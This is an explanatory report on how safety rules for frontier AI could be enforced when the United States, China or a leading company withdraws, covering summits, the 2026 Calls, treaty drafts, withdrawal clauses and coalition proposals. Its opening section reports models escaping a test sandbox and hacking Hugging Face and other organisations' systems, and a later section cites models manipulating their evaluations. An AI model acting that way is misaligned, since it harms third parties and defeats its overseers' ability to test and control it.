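# Enforcing safety rules on frontier AI development when a dominant state or company withdraws

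## Frontier AI, existing safety rules and the forms withdrawal takes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and code, answer scientific questions and, given software tools, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers train a model over weeks or months, using chips to adjust billions of numbers inside it until it performs well on a very large body of text, code and other data. Few organisations can pay for the computing power this takes, which the field calls compute and measures in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips.

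The leading AI companies are American and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, are some months behind. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada build capable models with much less compute. In *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, a newspaper commentary of February 2025, Olson described the American firm Nvidia as an effective monopolist in the chips that train and run models, and noted that Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet control much of the cloud infrastructure. A state or company is a dominant actor when its share of frontier development is so large that rules that don't cover it leave much of the risk unaddressed. The United States plainly qualifies, China very probably does, and a single leading company might.

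Governments discuss the risks of misuse and loss of control. Misuse is a person using a model to do harm. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, has singled out biological weapons built with AI's help, cyberattacks by AI agents (models that act on their own through software) and the lethal use of autonomous systems, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Loss of control occurs when a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models escaped a "sandbox", a closed test environment, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests,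 according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

Both risks cross borders because developers sell access to their models over the internet to customers in most countries, and some, including DeepSeek, also publish their models' weights, the files of trained numbers. No government can recall those files once people abroad have copied them. In the July incident, OpenAI's models were under test when they reached Hugging Face, so a country that regulates only the products on sale in its territory would have had no say over the test, even if the victim had been one of its own companies.

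### What a system of rules has to do

Any system of safety rules requires four tasks: setting the rules, monitoring (gathering evidence on whether actors comply), judging whether that evidence amounts to a breach, and enforcing the rules. Enforcement means attaching a consequence to a breach, such as a fine, loss of market access, sanctions or a refusal to supply chips.

Nuclear arms control shows how different bodies can share this work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear sites and check the accounts of nuclear material. This monitoring is called verification, meaning that it can convince parties who distrust one another. The agency's Board of Governors judges whether a state has broken its obligations, and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions. In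 Iran's case, the board found non-compliance in 2005, and the Council imposed sanctions at the end of 2006.

For frontier AI, most of the work still falls to the developers, who write their own safety policies, test their own models, interpret the results and decide whether to hold a model back. The rules that exist beyond a company's own policy differ in legal force:

- Voluntary company pledges bind nobody in law, and a company that breaks one risks mainly its reputation.
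- Summit declarations commit governments politically, without any duty that a court or another state could enforce.
- Domestic law binds whoever operates in the territory, and it can reach foreign developers who sell there, as the European Union's AI Act does.
- Treaties bind the states that ratify them, but no treaty sets safety limits specifically for frontier models (the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law).

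International activity so far has mostly fallen into the first two categories, through a series of summits that began in Britain. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that acknowledged severe risks from frontier models and promised cooperation on them. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries, including the United States but not China, and the EU endorsed a statement on assessing such risks. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, the statement listed factors that governments might weigh, such as a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the setting in which people use it, but was not specific. Large developers also pledged at the two summits to test their systems with the new national AI safety institutes.

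The Paris summit of February 2025 shifted the emphasis to economic opportunity. About 60 countries signed its statement. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists China, India and Japan among the signatories, but the United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Olson reports that the US vice president, JD Vance, warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while a British spokesperson complained that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance. Across these three texts, Washington signed twice and refused once, and Beijing signed, stayed out and signed again. Governments can sign a declaration or refuse to with few consequences, so neither record is much of a guide to what either government would do with a treaty.

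In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

### The forms withdrawal takes

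Withdrawal covers leaving a set of rules, refusing to join it, and staying a member in name while ceasing to comply. These cases call for different responses because the other parties have different information and legal rights in each.

An open exit is the easiest form of withdrawal to see. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) notes that President Donald Trump has twice taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement on climate change. That agreement lets any party leave on a year's notice, so the exits broke no rule. The other members knew the United States was leaving and had time to decide what to do.

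A state that never joins is a non-party and owes the members nothing. The US refusal in Paris in 2025 is an example. Nobody can find a non-party in breach, so there is no compliance to judge. Members who want to change its behaviour have to rely on persuasion, payment or pressure.

Secret non-compliance is harder to deal with than open withdrawal. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout the 1980s while it secretly worked on a nuclear bomb, and inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. No AI treaty exists for a state to cheat on, but under a future one a government could agree to report every large training run and then leave out the one in a military data centre. The other members would keep restraining themselves, believing that everyone was doing the same.

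Companies can also withdraw, without diplomatic notice. In February 2025 Google removed from its published AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. Companies can also leave a market to escape its rules. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would keep its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the European Union, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulators. A developer that leaves a country's market gives up revenue there, but the country no longer has a legal hold over the developer, and the model still exists elsewhere.

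Finally, a state can cut off other countries' access to models or chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 through export controls, which are legal limits on selling or transferring goods, software or model access abroad. Such a cut-off need not breach any safety rule, but it gives a dominant state a way to retaliate. Washington might, for instance, answer a European fine on an American developer by restricting Europe's access to that developer's models. This example is hypothetical, but governments are already planning for dependence of this kind. Uppsala University (2026) describes a choice for countries that rely on foreign frontier AI. They can accept exposure to service restrictions and withheld capabilities, or they can limit adoption and risk falling behind economically and militarily. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen,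 argued in *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London* that a country should know who controls anything essential to it and what happens if access ends, and she applied this principle to computing power.

### September 2026

The summits had produced no binding rule by the summer of 2026, when the loss-of-control incidents became public. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that AI companies should improve their models more slowly and open their laboratories fully to independent evaluators. This approach, known as pacing, means slowing deliberately without halting, so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported the essay. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the fears overblown. Roytburg reports that Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was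 a "high IQ" president.

On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Stubb and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a one-page statement. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
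2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should start from the mechanisms they already have and consider founding an international institution. It would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together once AI capabilities pass certain thresholds.

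Press reports disagree on how many countries signed the statement. The Finnish president's list of 21 September has 22 names: leaders or ministers of 20 countries, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, plus the president of the European Commission. Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates are on it. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries in the version that the Dutch government released, and the statement stayed open to further endorsements. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India are not on the Finnish list. None of the 20 countries is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek or Moonshot.

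The Call is not binding, although some reports described its signatories as urging binding measures. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that it creates no agency, fixes no thresholds and sets up no testing regime. Its signatories ask companies for "mandatory" testing but name no authority that would require it. The proposed institution would set standards and help with monitoring. It might also bring states together to consider a crossed threshold, which comes close to adjudication, but the text does not mention enforcement.

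The drafters left these gaps partly on purpose. The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. InfoCom reports that Stubb told Politico he wanted to build momentum until the United States and China joined. He preferred a new body within the UN, modelled on the IAEA, but kept the form open to avoid a clash with governments that distrust the UN. Støre, too, compared the institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is weaker for enforcement against a dominant state, because the IAEA depends on the Security Council for sanctions, and the United States and China each hold a veto there.

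Trump answered the next day, telling the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. His reasons, as Kovac records them, were that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution, that whoever masters the technology first wins, and that the people warning about AI are the same people who had warned about global warming. He also said that "we have to be careful" and acknowledged that the technology brings challenges. Although he objected to international control, a week later he signed voluntary commitments with leading companies, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the research literature, superintelligence means AI that exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, but Trump had announced in his General Assembly speech that his government would use "super intelligence" as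 its word for all AI.

China also stayed off the list, but its public position was different. President Xi Jinping had said in July that no single country should dominate AI and had urged international cooperation, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. At the time, Beijing and Washington were discussing a channel for AI concerns. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the Call and asked the two powers to hold a dialogue like the one between Washington and Moscow at the height of the Cold War.

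The United States was also divided. France had organised a Security Council session on AI for 23 September, with Altman and Amodei scheduled to speak alongside Hugging Face's chief executive and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. The heads of two leading American developers were therefore due to ask the UN for something close to what their president had rejected a day earlier.

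### After the Call

France led the next effort. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron held a video meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, and the Élysée announced a "Paris Call" for AI safety and security. Its signatories agreed to support independent evaluation of advanced models, common standards for reporting incidents and early warnings about cyberattacks or loss of control. Developers would disclose known risks and build in ways to shut a model down. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) names six signatory states as France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All of them except France had already signed the September Call, but fifteen other governments that signed it did not sign the new text.

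The declaration gained more support among companies. Ten developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign. American companies therefore accepted, at least on paper, an international commitment that their own state declined, which makes it harder to treat "the United States" as a single actor that is either inside the rules or outside them. The commitment's reach is still limited. Google, Meta and the Chinese government did not sign, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* could not establish how anyone would enforce the declaration. The French communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews'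 *International security of the AI* (2026).

Britain and Japan joined the Paris meeting without signing. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported exchanges on risk assessment and said states could take different approaches to overseeing models. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to put AI at the forefront of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Unlike either Call, the G20 includes the United States and China. In the meantime Britain has worked bilaterally. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, which followed a ministerial meeting on 12 November, covers closer work between the two countries' AI institutes on testing and evaluation, and efforts to make international governance more "interoperable", but it commits the ministers to little more than exploring these areas.

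### The four questions

People who accept that frontier AI needs safety measures still disagree about what to do while the strongest actors stay outside common rules. Some hold that only an agreement binding both the United States and China would be worth much. Others want the remaining states to form a coalition and begin without them. A different camp would have the leading country and its companies restrain themselves first, in the hope that rivals will follow, and there are those who would do without an international agreement and rely on national measures and voluntary commitments. Four questions divide them:

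- Can anyone monitor an actor that is outside the rules? The evaluators in the Paris Call depend on developers who open their models by choice. A government or company that refuses them entry may still leave traces, in electricity use or chip purchases for example, and the dispute is over how much those traces reveal.
- Can other states make staying outside costly? They have large markets, and some of them make equipment that chip production needs. The United States can respond by restricting models or chips, so the cost may fall on the side that tries to impose it.
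- Would the remaining members hold together after the strongest one left? They would if the agreement were self-enforcing, meaning that each member preferred to keep it, given what the others would do if it left. Otherwise each exit gives the next member a reason to go.
- How do rivals respond when one leader slows down? They may slow down too, or they may use the time to catch up. Amodei's essay won public support from two direct competitors, though endorsing a slowdown costs a company far less than carrying one out.

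## The case for an agreement that binds both the United States and China

If the United States stops training more capable models and China continues, Chinese developers will catch up with American developers and then pass them. If China stops alone, American developers will extend their lead. In both cases dangerous systems will still be built, and the government that held back will have less influence over them. Supporters of an agreement between the two powers conclude that a rule binding only one of them would require that country to give up its position in exchange for delaying those systems.

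*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pact elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. These are estimates of how soon a rival could match the best current models. Nobody knows how far those models are from superintelligence, so a six-month delay could matter a great deal or hardly at all.

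The two powers also have most of the means to press others to comply. American companies design most AI chips, and the countries that hold many of them depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. A coalition without the United States would be trying to withhold chips that American firms design, although Taiwan and the Netherlands control crucial steps in making them. A coalition without China would face a country that is building its own chip industry. If both joined, along with their close allies, hardly any other country could produce state-of-the-art AI hardware, according to a post by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work.

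The strength of this argument depends on the danger. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, one holdout is enough to defeat the rules. The argument is weaker for the incidents of July 2026, because an American law on how companies isolate models during tests would have covered the sandbox escape at OpenAI, whatever China did.

### The draft by Scher and colleagues

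Scher and colleagues drafted the full text of such an agreement, in fifteen articles with commentary. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers can show that they know how to control it, which Scher's group thinks may take decades. The group holds that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies such a halt. They call their numbers best guesses and concede that no government is yet willing to sign.

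The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others. A technical body under a director-general would run the system day to day, and either council member could veto its decisions. The first set of rules limits the compute that a training run may use:

| Size of the training run | What a member state must do |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibit it |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Prohibit it |
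| Above 10²² FLOP but under these limits | Report the code and data beforehand, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Nothing |

By mid-2025, developers had already exceeded the top limit. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 existing models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models. Further training has a separate limit because many of the models' weights are already public, so governments could realistically prevent only large modifications, which need many chips.

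Chips are the second concern. Members would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a declared facility open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The 16-chip threshold is based on the training limits. At half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster of that size could do little. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

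Members would also track new chips from the factory onwards and stop production wherever they could not track them. Inspectors and instruments inside the declared facilities would check that the chips were running permitted work. If the checks proved inadequate, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

The third set of rules restricts research, which Scher and colleagues regret having to do. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year as methods improve. At that pace, a run just under 10²² FLOP, which would need no approval, could match one of today's 10²⁴ FLOP runs in a little over four years. Members would therefore prohibit or supervise work on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training spread across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on specific uses such as medical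 diagnosis would remain unrestricted. Each state would set penalties, while American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Such oversight is conceivable because the leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, but a government that tells scientists what they may not study or publish will meet legal resistance. In the United States the nearest precedent is the secrecy of nuclear weapons data, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution allows the government to impose secrecy on privately produced data.

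Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-parties, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other. Any sale of chip-making equipment, even between members, would need the consent of the whole council, because a state might join, build up an industry and then leave. Non-parties could still rent computing power in monitored facilities, unless members chose to stop that too.

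When one member suspects another, the response escalates:

1. The accused state acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
2. The council can order a challenge inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, and call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence may take "protective actions", which run from cyber sabotage to the seizure or bombing of data centres.

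The last step also applies to non-parties, and members promise not to retaliate against a measured use of it. Scher and colleagues justify it by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one, so other governments could well reject the claim.

The procedure has a gap when the suspected violator is the United States or China. The council decides by consensus and at first has only those two members, so either could refuse an inspection of a site on its own territory or block a finding against itself. Each country would then have to enforce the agreement against the other, relying on its own intelligence service and its freedom to act on what that service finds. The agreement helps mainly by giving both countries better evidence and a shared definition of a breach.

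The draft is also dated. Scher and colleagues assumed that the models of August 2025 could do little to advance AI research by themselves, so controlling new training would be enough. They warned that once models could do such work, governments would also have to supervise the everyday running of models, which is more invasive. By September 2026, Amodei was citing AI's growing role in building new models as a reason to slow down.

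### How non-parties could undermine it

Even if both the United States and China joined, other countries could undermine the agreement in several ways, which MIRI's team has listed. A non-party could build superintelligence itself, host secret projects for a member, or recruit researchers who no longer wish to live under the restrictions. Few people can advance the frontier, so a handful of recruits would matter. A non-party could also keep improving algorithms and chips until small clusters became dangerous. Its companies, without compliance costs, could undercut companies in member states, and those companies would then lobby their governments to stay out or leave.

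Watching non-parties also costs money. The burden is heaviest at first, when there are many countries to watch and few to share the work, and it discourages small states from joining. A non-party might also race to build superintelligence if it judges that it can finish before anyone stops it. Members with their own chips might then abandon the agreement and race as well.

MIRI proposes incentives for countries that join and restrictions on those that don't. Members would share computing power for approved uses, and the richer ones would pay much of the cost of monitoring. Non-parties would face import bans on their AI services as well as the embargo on chips, and their existing hardware would wear out. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to assist banned research anywhere. These measures look plausible against a country that has few chips and cannot make them. They would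 be much weaker against China and weaker still against the United States, which is the best evidence in the post for insisting that the agreement bind both.

The historical examples are less reassuring. Scher and colleagues at MIRI cite the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as models for handling defiant states, but they concede that the sanctions did not stop North Korea from building a bomb.

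### The Manhattan Trap

All this assumes that the two governments would want to sign. Many American writers on AI strategy expect that they would not, because superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and so they argue that the United States has to build it first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premise about military advantage for the sake of argument and argues that it leads to cooperation.

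The argument for racing assumes that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions imply three dangers. First, a rival that sees such a weapon coming has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished, and data centres are hard to hide. Second, overwhelming another nuclear power would take a sudden leap in capability, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Third, whoever commanded the system would also dominate their own country, which endangers the democracy that an American project is meant to defend.

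With these dangers in view, they say, each side would rather that neither raced, and would race only if it expected the other to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with payoffs, in which higher numbers are better:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 10 for each | US 0, China 2 |
| **The US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

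If the American government expected China to hold back, it would hold back too, since that would be worth 10 to it and racing only 2. If it expected China to race, it would race, since racing would be worth 1 and holding back 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

The payoffs also determine how much trust an agreement needs. Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement can work even if verification is far from perfect. They also think that fear of war might be enough to enforce it, without the strikes that Scher and colleagues provide for.

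The result depends on the value of 2 that the table gives to racing alone. If that value were 9, the required confidence would rise from 11 per cent to 50 per cent. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and holding back is never the better choice, however high the confidence. Donald Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A president who believes this values victory above mutual restraint, so the argument will not persuade him unless he changes his mind about the danger.

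Katzke and Futerman imagine a harder case, in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. The United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. To reverse that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent. Washington would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build, compared with 11 per cent in the table. Verification that was good enough under the table's assumptions would fall far short in this case.

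Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because civilian and military uses look alike and spread through the whole economy, but they expect a superintelligence project to stand out as a distinct, very large undertaking. However, companies train the frontier models of 2026 for sale, and superintelligence might emerge from a series of such products, each a little better than the last. Neither government would then face a clear moment at which to hold back. Gradual progress would also make a decisive advantage less likely, which weakens the reason to race.

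### How a member could leave

An agreement between sovereign states has to provide for one of them wanting to withdraw. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this problem for a cap on training compute, like that of Scher and colleagues, signed by China and the members of NATO. Finke assumes that the signatories cannot shut down one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

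The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets the general rules for leaving a treaty. Article 54 allows a state to withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time with the consent of all the parties. Under Article 56, a state cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Article 62 also allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of the state's consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations it still has to perform.

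Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply if a non-party gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. That would be hard to argue, because negotiators who had written rules about non-parties could hardly claim they had not foreseen one catching up. A state that wanted this protection would do better to have it written into the agreement.

Arms control treaties usually have an "extraordinary events" clause, which lets a party withdraw if it decides that such events, related to the subject of the treaty, have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give notice and state its reasons. It judges for itself whether those reasons are good enough, and other members can do little beyond disputing them, as they did when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher et al. and Finke both keep a version of the clause but differ on how much notice a departing state must give.

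Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal. The concern is that a non-party that was far behind could obtain enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and begin to build a data centre. The fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but developers completed the quickest frontier facility so far in about four. If the notice period were longer than that, the newcomer might overtake members while they were still bound. Four months is short by the standards of other treaties. In a set of 86 agreements, about 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less. Finke would reconsider the figure if members could reliably prevent or predict a non-party's acquisition of chips, or if construction times changed.

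Scher and colleagues ask for 12 months' notice because they are worried about what a departing state might do. During that year it would have to surrender or disable all its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under supervision, and it would remain subject to protective actions afterwards. They note that this goes further than any past treaty they know of. If the United States were leaving, the other members would be asking it to dismantle its AI industry first, and only China would have much chance of making it comply. A four-month period gives the remaining members little time to respond if the strongest of them leaves, but a period long enough to protect them exposes a member with a genuine reason to leave. Finke accepts the first risk and Scher's group the second.

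Finke would also limit how long the agreement lasts. A new organisation, founded at the outset, would spend five years working out the conditions under which members could safely raise the compute limit. The conditions would have to address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research before they knew which measures they needed. Because AI develops much faster, Finke would have the limits apply from the first day and postpone only the decision on how to relax them.

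Finke acknowledges that a known end date has drawbacks. Developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last year stockpiling chips and preparing their largest training runs. Companies and governments would also know when to concentrate their lobbying.

Finke would drop the exit clause if no non-party could realistically build frontier AI. The clause is meant to let members respond to a newcomer. Without that threat, it would mainly give a member tired of the limits a lawful way out, which Article 56 would normally deny if the treaty had no exit clause. Finke cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which bound its signatories for about 14 years without such a clause and was relatively successful, and contrasts it with the disputed exits from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. One naval treaty, which several parties breached in letter or spirit,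 is weak evidence, and Finke accepts that a state with no lawful exit is more likely to cheat. Still, the reasoning favours wide membership, because the fewer capable states remain outside, the harder it is for any member to argue that it has to leave.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are a long way from a binding agreement. They had held no official talks on AI safety for two years when Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 and 25 September 2026. The White House then announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The two sides published separate accounts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American account uses "super intelligence" throughout and the Chinese account uses "AI", although the White House also said the leaders had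 agreed on the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November. The Korea Times took this to mean the meeting that Trump and Xi were expected to hold that month, when China was to host the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen.

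The announcement set no date for the channel to open. As InfoCom pointed out, it also did not settle which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. It does not limit training, chips or research. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke at the White House of keeping AI "always under human control".

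Scher and colleagues expected a slow approach. Their hypothetical timetable begins with a joint declaration by the heads of state, voluntary sharing of information and early work on verification. The second stage adds secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and binding limits come only after that. The channel announced in September matches one item in the second stage, but the announcement did not include advance notice of training runs or early work on verification.

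A week before the September summit, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued against going further, saying that China had "already rejected" slowing down and that nobody could verify its promises. Associated Press also reported the view of Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, that the two countries should build up their dialogue because the need for cooperation is growing. Chinese officials are suspicious too. The Korea Times commentary *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a warning from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. Years of American export controls make that fear understandable, and an agreement that restricted chips would have to overcome it.

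Some who favour talks would therefore not attempt a treaty now. The Korea Times commentary recommends that each side learn what the other fears and how it is responding, and that both keep these discussions separate from trade disputes. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, want experts to exchange testing methods without binding commitments. Both proposals are realistic, but neither would restrain a government that decided to race.

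*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, and on which steps in AI development each would slow or pause if those signs appeared. The signs might include a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI itself, more skilful attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, or an unusual jump in chip use. The agreement would go further than an exchange of views but stop short of a ban, and the governments would not negotiate a general speed limit or try to agree on privacy, censorship or military use. Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who used to head Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and the consequences serious enough, that complying becomes the sensible choice.

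This asks less of the two governments than the draft by Scher and colleagues, since development continues until a warning sign appears. It also leaves more room for dispute, because officials could argue for months over whether a model had tried to deceive its testers, whereas a training run either exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP or does not. Satellites and purchase records might reveal a jump in chip use, but the other two signs appear only inside the laboratory, where the rival government has no access. Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators access inside companies would help detect those signs, but as Wagman notes, it would not show either government whether the other country's companies had continued in secret.

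## The case for a coalition of other states

The United States and China may take years to trust each other enough to sign a binding agreement, and every other country bears the risk in the meantime. Advocates of a coalition want the middle powers, meaning other states with economic or technical influence, to start without them. These states would adopt safety rules among themselves, use their combined influence against governments and companies that ignore the rules, and let the United States and China join later.

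Middle powers would give up less by restraining AI development than the two leaders would. The United States would lose its lead if it stopped alone, whereas Kenya and Norway have no lead to lose. Only a few middle powers, such as France with Mistral and Canada with Cohere, would be holding back a developer of their own. Middle powers also have a good deal to bargain with. The Taipei Times (2026) lists the EU's economy, India and Japan as the world's fourth- and fifth-largest economies, Canadian energy, Brazilian and Australian natural resources, and British finance, and argues that an alliance of middle powers could rival the influence of the United States and China. Most of these assets have little to do with AI, so they would provide leverage only if governments let a dispute about AI affect the rest of their trade.

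A coalition might also ease the distrust between the United States and China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when great powers cannot verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, technically capable states between them can mediate and certify. The study compares South Korea, Singapore and India, which gain influence by delaying and hedging, by siding with each power on selected issues, and by translating between rival sets of rules. For example, a Singaporean institute could test an American and a Chinese model against the same standard and report to both governments, provided both laboratories gave it access.

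### An agreement against superintelligence

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes the most ambitious plan of this kind. The paper argues that middle powers can neither win a race to superintelligence nor order the leaders to stop. A government in that position may ally itself with one great power and hope to keep its sovereignty afterwards, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". This works only if the ally wins, keeps control of what it has built and then chooses to respect the government's sovereignty.

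The drafters expect the first state that fully automates AI research to pull further and further ahead until nobody can resist it. They therefore reject the comfort that some people take from nuclear deterrence, in which rivals could settle into a stable balance because each could destroy the other. The case for the heavy sacrifices in their plan depends on the assumption that a lead would keep growing. That is far from certain, since Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of American ones.

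The agreement would take effect once its signatories held at least 20 per cent of world GDP and at least 20 per cent of world population. Until then, governments could show one another that they were willing to act by signing, without provoking Washington or Beijing, and none would pay for sanctions too weak to hurt their target. The drafters consider 20 per cent high enough to put real pressure on a great power and low enough to reach without a great power signing.

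Members would then accept limits themselves. The plan leaves the details of those limits to a separate verification framework, for which it suggests the articles of Scher and colleagues' draft that restrict training, chips and research. The plan itself is meant to push other states into that framework, first through trade. Members would stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services.

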